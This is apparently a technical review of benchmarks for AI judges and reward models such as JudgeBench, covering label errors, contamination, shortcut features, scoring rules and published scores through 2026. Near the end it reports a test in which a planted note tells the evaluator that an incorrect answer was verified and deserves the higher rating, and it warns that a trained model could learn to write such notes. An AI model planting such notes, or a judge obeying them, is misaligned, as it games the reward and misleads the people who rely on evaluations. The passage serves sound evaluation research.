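| Knowledge | 154 | 102 | 97 | 14 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 44 | 41 | 3 |
| Coding | 42 | 37 | 37 | 1 |
| Total | 350 | 249 | 241 | 21 |

The method flagged about 9% of the fitted JudgeBench pairs. The rate was highest for knowledge questions, at 14%. Land and Bikel attribute the clearest cases among these mainly to the extra options in MMLU-Pro. The pair about the circle was one of three mathematics pairs they removed before fitting because the models' verdicts produced no clear winner, so it is not among the 21. They also removed five knowledge pairs on which every generative model had agreed with the label.

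Land and Bikel do not explain why they began with 249 pairs rather than 350. Their filters account for only the eight pairs just described. They also used only 380 of RewardBench 2's 475 factual items and 112 of its 160 items with added constraints, so the cause is probably a general selection step rather than a problem with JudgeBench. A third of the knowledge pairs are missing but only an eighth of the coding pairs, so the flagged share could be different in the full set.

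The precision figures also depend on language models for both the flags and the reference labels. GPT-5.4 produced the reference labels and was the highest-rated of the 114 models whose verdicts determined the flags. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct label, and GPT-5.4 may then confirm that the label is wrong. Land and Bikel partly addressed this by reading every item with a score above 0.05, which included 12 of the 21 flagged JudgeBench pairs. All eight pairs that they print have a real defect, though in several the defect is an ambiguity rather than a clear error.

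Hard items can also look mislabelled. The audit included 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts and validated by other experts. Land and Bikel treated all of its labels as correct, but the method still flagged six (3.6%). On these, weak models guessed and strong models agreed on a tempting wrong option. At the same rate, about nine of JudgeBench's 21 flags would be false alarms. This estimate is rough because some of the six GPQA labels may be wrong, but it is a good reason not to delete a pair just because a statistical method has flagged it.

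### What label errors do to a score

Suppose that a judge picks the truly better answer with probability a, that a share e of the labels are reversed, and that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors. The judge matches the label when it is right about a correctly labelled pair or wrong about a mislabelled one:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If e, the share of pairs with wrong labels, is 5%, a perfect judge scores 95%, a judge with a true accuracy of 90% scores 86%, and one with 80% scores 77%. A judge that guesses still scores 50%. Label errors multiply the gap between any two judges by 1 − 2e, which here shrinks it by a tenth. A team that knows e can calculate a judge's true accuracy as (observed accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e).

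For JudgeBench, if 81% of the 21 flags were real errors, the label error rate e would be about 7% and a perfect judge would score about 93%. Errors the audit missed would lower that limit further. Any errors that are ambiguities rather than reversed labels would need separate treatment.

When two answers are equally good, the label is effectively random. If 5% of pairs are like this, a perfect judge that is forced to choose matches half of those labels on average and scores 97.5%. But Tan and colleagues count a tie in both orders as an error, so a perfect judge that correctly rates these answers as equal scores 95%.

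Judges' mistakes are often related to label errors, because a wrong label may reflect a mistake that many judges would also make. Those judges are then marked correct for making it. Suppose 7% of the labels in a set are wrong. One judge is right on 97% of the correctly labeled pairs and agrees with 5% of the wrong labels. Another is right on 95% of the correctly labeled pairs but agrees with half of the wrong labels. The first scores 90.6% and the second 91.9%, so the less accurate judge ranks higher. A few wrong labels will rarely change the order of judges whose scores are far apart, but they easily can when the leading judges are within a few points of one another.

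### A judge that agrees with the mistakes

If 7% of labels are reversed, a judge can score above 93% only by agreeing with some of the wrong ones. Such agreement can be a sign of contamination, meaning that the test's items or close copies of them were in the judge's training data. A judge that compares the answers on their merits should usually disagree with a wrong label, but one that has learned the labels will repeat their errors.

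Land and Bikel found one reward model that fits this pattern. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks highly on RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels in the preference tests, compared with 38% for the other reward models. Weakness alone does not explain the 78%, because a generally weak judge would be guessing and would agree with about half of the wrong labels on pairs. On multiple-choice questions about facts, the model showed no unusual agreement with flagged labels.

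Its developers trained it on about 40 million preference pairs from public collections, which overlap with the sources of these tests. They have not released the training data, so Land and Bikel could not check it for the test items. Other explanations are possible. The developers may have chosen among versions of the model by their scores on public tests, or used synthetic data shaped by those tests. The model may also have learned the same rule that produced the labels, such as preferring a terse accurate answer to a useful answer with one flaw, without seeing the test items. In each case, its score would exaggerate how well it judges new answers, but only training on the test items is contamination in the strict sense.

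Tan and colleagues suspected that RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, was contaminated. The best reward model reached 97% on its mathematics and coding pairs, while the top reward models got 64% on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues point out that developers often train reward models on PRM800K, the collection that supplied RewardBench's mathematics pairs. JudgeBench is also harder by design, so the gap alone doesn't show how much of the 97% came from training on PRM800K.

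### Labels that a judge can guess from the surface

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied whether judges notice small changes to scientific claims. As part of that study, they trained simple predictors on public test sets to measure how often a judge could guess the label without checking either answer. One predictor used only the length of an answer. Another used ten counts and rates, such as those for line breaks, digits, capital letters and hedging words. The last used short strings of characters, which reveal style but also some content. None of them could compare an answer with the evidence for it.

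The five sets were RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, MT-Bench and HelpSteer2. The often-quoted range of 55% to 67% covers only the first four, because HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of individual answers rather than pairs. Chen and colleagues did not test JudgeBench.

| Set | Source of the labels | Pairs | Labels recovered from surface form |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
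| RewardBench | Construction of the pair | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Construction of the pair | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Construction of the pair | 3,981 | 54.7% |

Some of the same researchers had built a set of scientific claims in which each label followed directly from how the answer was produced. The predictors recovered 99.6% of those labels, where guessing would give 50%, so a judge's agreement with the labels would be almost no evidence that it can recognize correct answers.

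RewardBench constrained the length of the better answers to keep judges from scoring well by preferring long ones, but this overcorrected. In the released set, the better answer is the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs, so a reward model that simply prefers shorter answers would score well above chance.

These figures limit how much of a score could come from surface features, but they do not show that any judge uses those features. Chen and colleagues trained the predictors on labels from the same set, while a prompted judge normally sees no labels. The patterns also carried over poorly from one set to another. Only two of the 20 possible transfers were feasible, and in both, the predictor's chance-corrected agreement with the labels was below 0.16. A reward model trained on data from the same source could still learn these patterns.

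Suppose a judge scores 90% on RewardBench, where a surface rule gets 62.4% of the pairs right. Even if the judge is right on all of those pairs, it must also be right on another 27.6% of the set, which is nearly three quarters of the pairs the rule gets wrong. Surface features alone could fully explain a score of 62%, but not one of 90%.

Chen and colleagues also argue that the problem is largely hidden when predictors see one answer at a time. Their results don't support this well, because they compare chance-corrected agreement for single answers with plain accuracy for pairs, which are different scales. Chance-corrected agreement on RewardBench is 0.303 for single answers and 0.249 for pairs, so the labels were slightly easier to recover from single answers. Testing with pairs is still sensible if the judge will see pairs, because a rule such as "choose the shorter one" needs both answers.

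RM-Bench came closest to chance, and Chen and colleagues recommend its three-style design. But shortening an answer enough to remove a shortcut can also remove what made it better, and the same design produced many of the bad labels in Land and Bikel's audit. The hardest chat comparisons pair a very short correct answer with a long, well-formatted answer that contains an error. Land and Bikel flagged 112 of these 349 comparisons, or 32%. In one, the prompt asks for a program that finds the elements two arrays have in common. The answer labeled better restates the task in a sentence and contains no code, while the other answer provides a working program.

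### Auditing a new set

A team that builds its own pairs can combine these methods, starting with the checks that take the least effort. These remove defects that would otherwise waste the reviewers' time.

1. Record where each question and key came from, which model and prompt produced each answer, and which check assigned the label. Chen and colleagues ask test builders to publish this information so that others can look for shortcuts. Where a dataset adapts an older one, compare a sample of questions with the originals. That would have exposed the hawk question.

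2. Compare the two final answers directly, ignoring format, and remove the pair if they match. This would have caught the circle pair and the puzzle about two triangles. For programs, confirm that each failure comes from the code and not from a missing library, and add tests for a sample of the programs that passed.

3. Have a varied group of models judge every pair without seeing the label. Rank the pairs by how often the strongest models reject it, or use the two-ceiling comparison if there are enough models to estimate abilities. Include pairs on which the models are unanimous. Land and Bikel had to remove these before fitting, but among the 27 items whose label every generative model rejected, they judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to be matters of taste.

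4. Give the flagged pairs to people who know the subject, together with a random sample of unflagged pairs, and hide both the labels and the flags. Let the reviewers answer "both", "neither" or "unclear". Suppose that they find 24 bad pairs among 30 flagged ones in a set of 350, and one among 50 of the remaining 320. The best estimate is about 30 bad pairs, or 9%. But one error in 50 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from almost zero to nearly 11%, so the total could be as high as 17%. A larger sample of unflagged pairs would narrow this range more than further work on the flagged ones.

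5. Correct or remove pairs only on the reviewers' decision. Deleting whatever strong models reject would raise those models' scores automatically. If the models that raised the flags are also the judges under test, report their scores both before and after the corrections.

6. Test simple rules on the corrected set, such as choosing the longer answer, the shorter one, or the one with more formatting. Then train a small classifier on surface features, keeping all the pairs from one question in the same fold, and repeat the exercise with shuffled labels to confirm that its accuracy falls to chance. With 350 pairs, a useless rule will often score anywhere from 45% to 55%, so a small set can reveal only strong shortcuts. Report the best rule's accuracy next to the judge's, and the judge's accuracy on the pairs where that rule fails.

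7. Keep some pairs private, and save the wrong labels that the reviewers found. A judge that does much better on the public pairs than on comparable private ones, or that agrees unusually often with the discarded labels, may have learned the test.

Some of the verdicts for the third step may already exist. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* flags ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults for expert review, and comes with results from 180 models on 21,905 questions. The lab also publishes verdicts from 19 models on the 350 pairs of Tan and colleagues. That is a small number of models for estimating abilities, but it is enough to list the pairs where the better judges' verdicts repeatedly contradict the label.

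## Running the test and reading the score

Even with sound pairs, a judge's score depends on how a team sets up the model, how the judge records its verdict, and how the team combines the verdicts. Each of these choices has changed a judge's score by more than ten points.

### Setting up the run

A team should choose the prompt before the run and use it unchanged for every pair and every judge. Tan and colleagues mostly used a prompt from Arena-Hard, a chatbot leaderboard that relies on an AI judge. The judge must answer the question itself, then analyse the two answers, then choose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". The researchers ignored the difference between "better" and "much better", which left only A, B and tie.

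GPT-4o scored 56.6% on the 350 pairs with this prompt. It scored 50.9% with a shorter prompt that called for only the better answer and allowed no ties. ChatEval, a system in which two copies of GPT-4o discuss the answers for up to four turns and then score them, reached only 34.0% on the same pairs.

Some calls fail or return no valid verdict. Teams usually count these as errors, but they should also report accuracy on the valid verdicts alone. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, ran 17 judges on JudgeBench's 350 pairs. Qwen3.6 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 72.3% with failed calls counted as errors and 87.5% with them excluded. Its failures included malformed verdicts and calls that exceeded the host's rate limits. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone choosing a service, while the higher one is closer to the model's ability. Even the higher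 figure may be inflated, because the pairs that got a valid verdict may have been easier than the rest.

A judge that scores answers one at a time needs a scale with enough levels to limit ties. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had judges score 16 answers to each of 300 prompts and checked whether the top-scoring answer was correct. On a scale from 1 to 6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave the top score to about 10 of the 16 answers on average. With ties split evenly, it picked a correct answer for 67.3% of prompts. On a scale from 1 to 100, about two answers shared the top score, and it picked a correct answer for 90.7% of prompts.

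Part of the test is also worth running twice. Li and colleagues ran one judge twice on all 350 pairs, and seven verdicts changed between rounds. The changes mostly cancelled out, so the number of pairs it judged correctly changed by only one.

### Combining two verdicts

Many judges have a position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The judge therefore sees each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Tan and colleagues combine the two verdicts as follows:

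| | Second verdict correct | Second verdict a tie | Second verdict incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict correct | Right | Right | Wrong |
| First verdict a tie | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| First verdict incorrect | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The score is a form of order-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs a judge gets right when its verdict must stay the same after the answers swap places. The rule is slightly lenient, because a pair still counts as correct if the judge declares a tie in one order and picks the correct answer in the other.

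### What a judge scores when it knows nothing

The chance rate under this rule depends on how the judge guesses.

| Behaviour of the judge | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | One verdict is correct and the other incorrect | 0% |
| Always declares a tie | Two ties | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | ½ × ½ | 25% |
| Picks evenly among A, B and tie | Three of nine equally likely outcomes are right | 33% |
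| Follows a stable but irrelevant feature | The same answer wins twice and is correct half the time | 50% |

An example of the last behaviour is a judge that always prefers the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. Its verdicts are always consistent, but they don't depend on which answer is correct.

A judge that guesses independently has an expected score of at most one third. If it declares a tie with probability t and otherwise tosses a coin, its expected score is (1 − t)(1 + 3t)/4, which is largest when t is one third.

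Tan and colleagues use 50% as their random baseline and describe GPT-4o with the short prompt as no better than random guessing. That is true only if GPT-4o guesses consistently. If a judge reliably reaches the right verdict on a share k of the pairs and guesses on the rest with a success rate of g, its score is k + (1 − k)g. If GPT-4o's guesses were coin tosses, its score of 50.9% would put k at about 35%. If they followed a stable irrelevant feature instead, k would be only 2%.

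The number of contradictions helps to distinguish random guessing from a stable preference. A judge that guesses at random contradicts itself on half of the pairs it guesses, while a judge with a stable preference never does. This difference isn't visible in a report that gives only the final score.

The same problem affects the fine-tuned judges, which are language models trained further on examples of judgments. Tan and colleagues found that all of them except two from the Chinese company Skywork scored well below 50%, though most scored above the 25% expected from tossing a coin. Three versions of a judge called Prometheus 2 scored between 34.9% and 40.3%, so they probably had some ability to recognise the correct answer, but not much.

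Low scores had different causes. PandaLM returned a tie in 479 of its 700 runs and scored 13.1%. JudgeLM-7B gave contradictory verdicts on 59.7% of the pairs, more than random guessing would, and scored 25.1%. Both could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Tan and colleagues had to cut off the beginning of long answers.

Position bias can limit a judge's score. With the short prompt, which allowed no ties, the small open model Mistral-7B chose the first answer in 624 of 700 runs and the second in only 76. To get a pair right, it had to choose the first answer in one run and the second in the other. It could therefore have got at most 76 of the 350 pairs right, or 21.7%, and it actually scored 7.4%.

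Reward models have a different chance rate from judges. Swapping the answers does not change a reward model's scores, so random scoring gets 50%. This makes the comparison unfair to judges. Skywork built both a judge and a reward model on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The judge scored 53.4% and the reward model 62.3%. But the judge contradicted itself on 18.9% of the pairs and never declared a tie, so half credit for each contradiction would have raised its score to 62.9%. The scoring rule therefore accounts for the whole gap between these two models, although Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models generally outperform judges.

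### Order-averaged accuracy and four-way tests

Giving half credit when a judge contradicts itself after the answers are swapped is one form of order-averaged accuracy. A judge that can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones scores about 50% on it, even if it always picks the first answer. This makes the score easier to interpret, but it hides position bias.

Another form averages the judge's probabilities before choosing a winner. Let p₁ be the probability that a judge gives to the first answer it sees. Li and colleagues compute the averaged probability that A is better as

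½ [p₁(A, B) + 1 − p₁(B, A)].

Suppose A is correct. The judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first. When B comes first, it gives B 0.6 and A 0.4. The average for A is 0.65, so the judge gets the pair right. Under Tan and colleagues' rule, the pair counts as wrong because the two verdicts contradict each other.

The choice of rule matters most for judges that often contradict themselves. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on 71.7% of the JudgeBench pairs in a single order, but on only 58.3% in both orders. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, was right on 93.1% in a single order and 92.9% in both. The gap between the two models is 21 points when judges are scored on a single order and 35 points when they must be right in both.

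Testing in only one order is risky because the correct answer may come first more often than second. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that one judge returned the same verdict for every item and still had an accuracy of 58.1%, exactly the score for always choosing the first answer. The 95% interval was 56.2% to 59.9%, so the judge appeared significantly better than chance.

A four-way test shows the judge one correct answer and three incorrect ones, so its chance rate is 25%. A score of 40% is well above chance on such a test but below the 50% chance rate for order-averaged pairs. There is no simple conversion between the two kinds of score. If a judge had an 80% chance of preferring the correct answer to each incorrect one, and the three comparisons were independent, it would rank the correct answer first only 51% of the time. In practice, the comparisons share a question and a correct answer,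 so a judge that gets one right is more likely to get the others right.

### Sampling error

A set of 350 pairs is a sample from all the pairs that the same procedure could have produced. If a judge's accuracy is p on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-4o's original scores it comes to:

| Category | Pairs | GPT-4o's score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
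| Knowledge | 154 | 50.6% | ±8 points |
| Reasoning | 98 | 54.1% | ±10 points |
| Mathematics | 56 | 75.0% | ±11 points |
| Coding | 42 | 59.5% | ±15 points |
| All | 350 | 56.6% | ±5 points |

The coding score is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 45% to 74%. OpenAI's o3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right at its highest reasoning setting, but with so few pairs, even that score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 92%. Halving a margin of error takes four times as many pairs.

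The formula assumes the pairs are independent, but several pairs built from one question are not. Subramanian measured 76.7% accuracy for a small judge called Kev-4B on 1,350 RM-Bench comparisons that came from only 150 prompts. The simple formula gives a margin of about 2 points either way. Subramanian resampled whole prompts instead and got an interval from 71% to 81%, which is about twice as wide.

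### Comparing two judges

Two judges should see the same pairs, and the comparison should use the pairs on which they differ, because a pair that both get right or both get wrong gives no evidence about which judge is better.

Li and colleagues compared GPT-6 with Jev, a commercial decision model from the company TypeSafe. A decision model returns a probability for each allowed verdict in one step, without writing out reasoning. On the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, Jev made 75 errors and GPT-6 made 24. Both were wrong on 15 pairs, so GPT-6 alone was right on 60 and Jev alone on 9. GPT-6's accuracy was therefore higher by (60 − 9)/350, or 14.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 10.3 to 18.9.

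That result would have been clear without a paired calculation, which helps more when two judges make mostly the same errors. Suppose one judge makes 19 errors and another makes 24, with 17 in common. Treating the two scores as independent gives a difference of 1.4 points with a margin of error of 3.6. The paired calculation uses the seven pairs that only the better judge gets right and the two that only the worse judge gets right. It reduces the margin to 1.7, which is still too wide to show that the first judge is better.

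Two judges' scores on 350 pairs must differ by at least six pairs, or 1.7 percentage points, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the judges are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The two-sided probability that all disagreements favour the same judge is then 6.25% for five disagreements and 3.1% for six.

Testing many judges can also produce false positives. Comparing 17 judges with one another takes 136 comparisons, and if all the judges were equally good, about seven comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level. Subramanian ran 567 tests in six groups and applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests in a group grows.

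### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Tan and colleagues tested judges from several companies with the Arena-Hard prompt and their own combination rule. The last row of the table gives results for a reward model, whose chance rate is 50%.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
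| o3-mini (low) | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |

The four judges from o3-mini (low) to o3-mini (high) are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and all four beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high added 20 points on reasoning pairs and 17 on coding pairs, but only about 4 each on knowledge and mathematics pairs. The small gain on knowledge makes sense, since a judge that doesn't know a fact can't learn it by thinking longer.

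The five reward models scored between 59.4% and 64.3%. On coding pairs, four of them scored exactly 50%, which is their chance rate.

Li and colleagues tested newer judges on the same pairs in September 2026. Each judge returned only a verdict and a probability for each answer. The reasoning models ran at low effort.

| Judge | Right in one order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 52.3% |
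| GPT-4.1 | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.1% | 91.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.1% | 92.9% |

The right-hand column is the one to compare with Tan and colleagues' scores, although the prompts differ and their rule allows one tie. In that comparison, the best score for a general-purpose judge rose from 64.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 92.9% (GPT-6 Astra) in about two years.

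Subramanian published another set of scores in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 with thinking scored 94.7%, and GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% with reasoning and 84.4% without it. These scores average each judge's probabilities over the two answer orders, so they are not directly comparable with the 56.6% that Tan and colleagues reported for GPT-4o.

Subramanian also gives the share of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped. Subtracting half of that share from a judge's single-order accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of pairs it got right in both orders. This is about 93% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and about 80% for GPT-5.6 without it. Requiring a correct verdict in both orders barely changes the scores of strong reasoning models, but it lowers the score of Kev-4B, a decision model small enough to run on a laptop, from 66.6% to 44%.

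Reasoning also made a large difference to small models. Qwen3.5-4B scored 65.6% when it had to answer immediately and 84.0% when it could first write up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning, although Subramanian ran the second version in only one order. With reasoning, the four-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning. But it was slow, taking a median of 117 seconds per verdict on a laptop, while Kev-4B took 0.7 seconds per request.

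### Supplying a reference answer

Subramanian mainly studied whether decision models can replace slower judges, and tested 14 of them. They scored between 66.6% and 84.6% on JudgeBench when choosing between the two answers in a pair.

Subramanian then had GPT-5.6 with reasoning solve each problem and write a short reference answer. GPT-5.6 did not have the answer key, so its reference could be wrong. The decision model received the reference and one of the two answers at a time, and estimated the probability that their final answers agreed. The answer with the higher probability won.

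With this help, 11 of the 14 models scored between 90.3% and 93.4%, and were statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5 and from GPT-5.6 with reasoning. The other three scored 82.0%, 87.1% and 88.0%. Weak models gained the most. DReX v1.5, for example, rose from 69.1% to 90.3%, while d1-ultra, which scored highest without a reference, rose from 84.6% to 93.4%.

When GPT-5.6 supplies a reference answer, it does the difficult part and the decision model only compares final answers, so the judging is no longer reference-free. The best score is almost the same as GPT-5.6's own 93.1%, which is consistent with this. Comparing final answers works less well for programs, because two correct programs can look entirely different. With a reference, Kev-4B scored 93% on reasoning pairs but 79% on coding pairs.

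On questions without a single checkable answer, giving the judge a reference answer can make it less accurate. On a sample of RewardBench 2's requests with an added constraint, Kev-4B chose the right answer out of four 50% of the time when it worked through a checklist for each answer, and 28% of the time when it compared each answer with a reference. The reference gives one solution, and other answers can meet the constraint without resembling it.

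Where a single answer does exist, using a reference nearly removes the effect of style. On RM-Bench, Jev without a reference was 12.9 points less accurate when the incorrect answer was the more elaborate one than when the correct answer was. With a reference, that gap fell to 0.1 points. The method is also cheap when many answers share a question. Choosing among 16 answers with one reference and 16 calls to Jev cost about half a cent per prompt, compared with about eight cents for having GPT-5.6 reason about every answer. Jev's top choice was correct for 90.8% of prompts and GPT-5.6's for 91.2%.

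### Judging with documents and judging code

High scores on JudgeBench do not carry over to every paired test. On ContextualJudgeBench, where the judge must compare answers based on documents, Xu and colleagues also required the right verdict in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Their best judge, OpenAI's o1, scored about 55%, while the preview version of o1 scored 75.4% on JudgeBench under a very similar rule. Part of the difference may come from the criteria, because a judge can understand both answers and still be marked wrong if it values completeness and conciseness differently from Xu and colleagues.

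Jiang and colleagues tested 26 judges on CodeJudgeBench and found that reasoning models clearly outperformed the others. Even Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat judges of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically for judging. Swapping the order of the two programs still changed the accuracy of many judges substantially. CodeJudgeBench has many more coding pairs than JudgeBench's 42, so it can measure coding ability far more precisely, although many of its pairs share a coding problem.

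Both sets of scores date from 2025, when the strongest judges were models such as o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They are useful for comparing how difficult the tests were then, but are poor estimates of how judges such as GPT-6 would do.

### What the test can still distinguish

Stanford AIMS Lab lists JudgeBench as not saturated. That is reasonable for ordinary judges, since the 14 decision models are spread over 18 points and the test very clearly separates models with reasoning from those without it. The test is much less useful for ranking the strongest judges. They score between 93% and 95%, but a perfect judge would score only about 93% because some of the labels are wrong.

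Li and colleagues had a team member, who saw neither the labels nor the verdicts, judge every JudgeBench pair on which Jev or GPT-6 had been marked wrong. A language model judged the same pairs independently, and one of the researchers decided the cases where the two disagreed. The final human judgments confirmed five of GPT-6's 24 recorded errors and agreed with GPT-6 on two. The other 17 pairs had no clear winner, often because both answers were acceptable.

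Five confirmed errors are too few to show that another judge is better. A new judge could get all five right, match GPT-6 on every other pair, and still fall one pair short of the six needed for significance. The human check is also limited, because the reviewers belonged to the research team and looked at only seven of the pairs on which both judges had matched the label. They could have missed pairs where GPT-6 agreed with a wrong label.

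The test is still easy when the answers come from a different 2024 model. Li and colleagues ran GPT-6 on 170 of the pairs that Tan and colleagues had built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and it scored 94.7% with each pair shown in only one order. GPT-6 scored lower, at 88.2%, on 400 pairs they took from PPE, another collection with checkable answers. PPE therefore leaves more room for improvement, unless many of its labels are also wrong.

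Judges also have more room to improve on longer inputs. Subramanian tested judges on 243 pairs from LongRewardBench, whose contexts run from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scored 82.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 71.8%, although Opus had been slightly ahead on JudgeBench.

Judges with similar accuracy can also differ in how easily they are misled. Two decision models, Mercury-Decide and pplx-decider, scored 79.7% and 81.1% on JudgeBench. Subramanian then added a note to the incorrect answer in 300 pairs from JudgeBench and LLMBar, telling the evaluator that someone had verified the answer and that it deserved the higher rating. The note reversed 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's correct verdicts but only 4.7% of pplx-decider's. This difference matters to a team that plans to use a judge in training, because the model being trained could learn to write such notes.

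A larger set would help to separate the leaders if its new pairs are hard enough. Suppose one judge is right on 97% of pairs, another is right on 95%, and they disagree on 4%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 780 correctly labeled pairs, more than twice as many as JudgeBench has. Many of those pairs would not help to separate the judges. Across 4,850 items from JudgeBench and two other tests, Li and colleagues counted how many of 13 other judges got each item wrong. Nearly all of GPT-6's lead over Jev came from the 614 items that three to nine of those judges missed. Easier items had almost no effect on the gap, and on the hardest items both judges matched only 9.6% of the labels, many of which were questionable.

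## Whether the test measures judging or solving

A judge can identify the correct answer in a pair by solving the question itself and choosing the answer that matches its own, or by finding a mistake in the incorrect answer. Both methods earn the same score, but only the second might work on questions the judge cannot solve.

### The same models as solvers and judges

Tan and colleagues had four models answer the JudgeBench questions directly, then compared each model's accuracy as a solver with its accuracy as a judge.

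| Model and role | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, solver | 48.7% | 53.1% | 58.9% | 73.8% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o, judge | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solver | 61.0% | 62.2% | 60.7% | 88.1% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, solver | 48.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 57.7% |
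| Llama 3.1 405B, judge | 55.8% | 54.1% | 69.6% | 50.0% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, solver | 33.1% | 42.9% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, judge | 49.4% | 42.9% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 47.1% |

(The paper prints Llama's solver scores for reasoning and mathematics the other way round. But 67.86% is 38 of the 56 mathematics questions and 63.27% is 62 of the 98 reasoning questions, so the paper almost certainly swapped them.)

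Overall, every model except Gemini had judging and solving scores within about two points of each other. The gap varies much more by subject. All four models did better as judges in mathematics, although Llama did so by only one question. In coding, all four did better as solvers, by 14 to 38 points. Tan and colleagues conclude that judging ability is closely tied to solving ability, that mistakes in mathematics are relatively easy to spot, and that programs are relatively hard to evaluate.

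The close match between GPT-4o's overall solving and judging scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Its solving score was bound to be middling, because the test contains only questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The two scores also have different chance rates, 25% for a judge that tosses coins and about 10% for a solver that guesses among ten options. Matching averages also don't show that a model judged correctly on the same questions it solved. Finally, the Arena-Hard prompt makes the judge answer the question first, which builds in some link between solving and judging.

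### A judge that solves the question privately

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied surface features, modeled this link mathematically in *Competence, Not Accuracy*. They studied a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's instructions and keeps a revision only if the agent then scores better on questions with an answer key. They wanted to know when a judge could replace the key.

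Their model concerns questions with k possible answers, one of which is correct, and makes three assumptions:

- The judge privately works out its own answer, without being influenced by the answer it is grading. Its answer is correct with probability c, the judge's competence.
- When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to land on any of the k − 1 incorrect answers.
- The judge approves an answer that matches its own and rejects any other.

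The judge therefore approves a correct answer whenever its own answer is correct, which has probability c. It approves an incorrect answer only if it made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1).

To find the AUC, draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and let t and f be their chances of approval. The correct answer ranks higher if the judge approves it and rejects the other, with probability t(1 − f). The two tie if the judge approves both or neither, with probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f), and a tie counts as half. Adding the first probability to half of the second gives (1 + t − f)/2. Substituting the two approval rates gives

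AUC = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1)).

A judge with a competence of 0.7 on questions with four options approves 70% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, so its AUC is 0.5 + 1.8/6 = 0.80. A judge that solves the questions no better than chance, with a competence of 1/k (0.25 here), would approve 25% of both correct and incorrect answers, so its grading would also be no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50.

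The AUC depends on the number of possible answers because two mistakes are more likely to match by chance when there are fewer answers. On free-form questions, where such matches are rare, the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, or 0.85 for the same judge.

### When the judge and the generator make the same mistakes

Real mistakes are not spread evenly. Language models learn from similar data, and a tempting wrong option can attract both the generator and the judge. Let r be the share of incorrect answers that the judge approves because it made the same mistake. The formula becomes

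AUC = (1 + c − r)/2.

With c at 0.7, raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.60. When r is 0.5, the judge agrees with half of the incorrect answers, so it must be wrong on at least half of those questions, and 0.7 can only be its competence on the questions that the generator got right. This can happen when the correct and incorrect answers come from different questions, because the judge will often get the same questions wrong as the generator.

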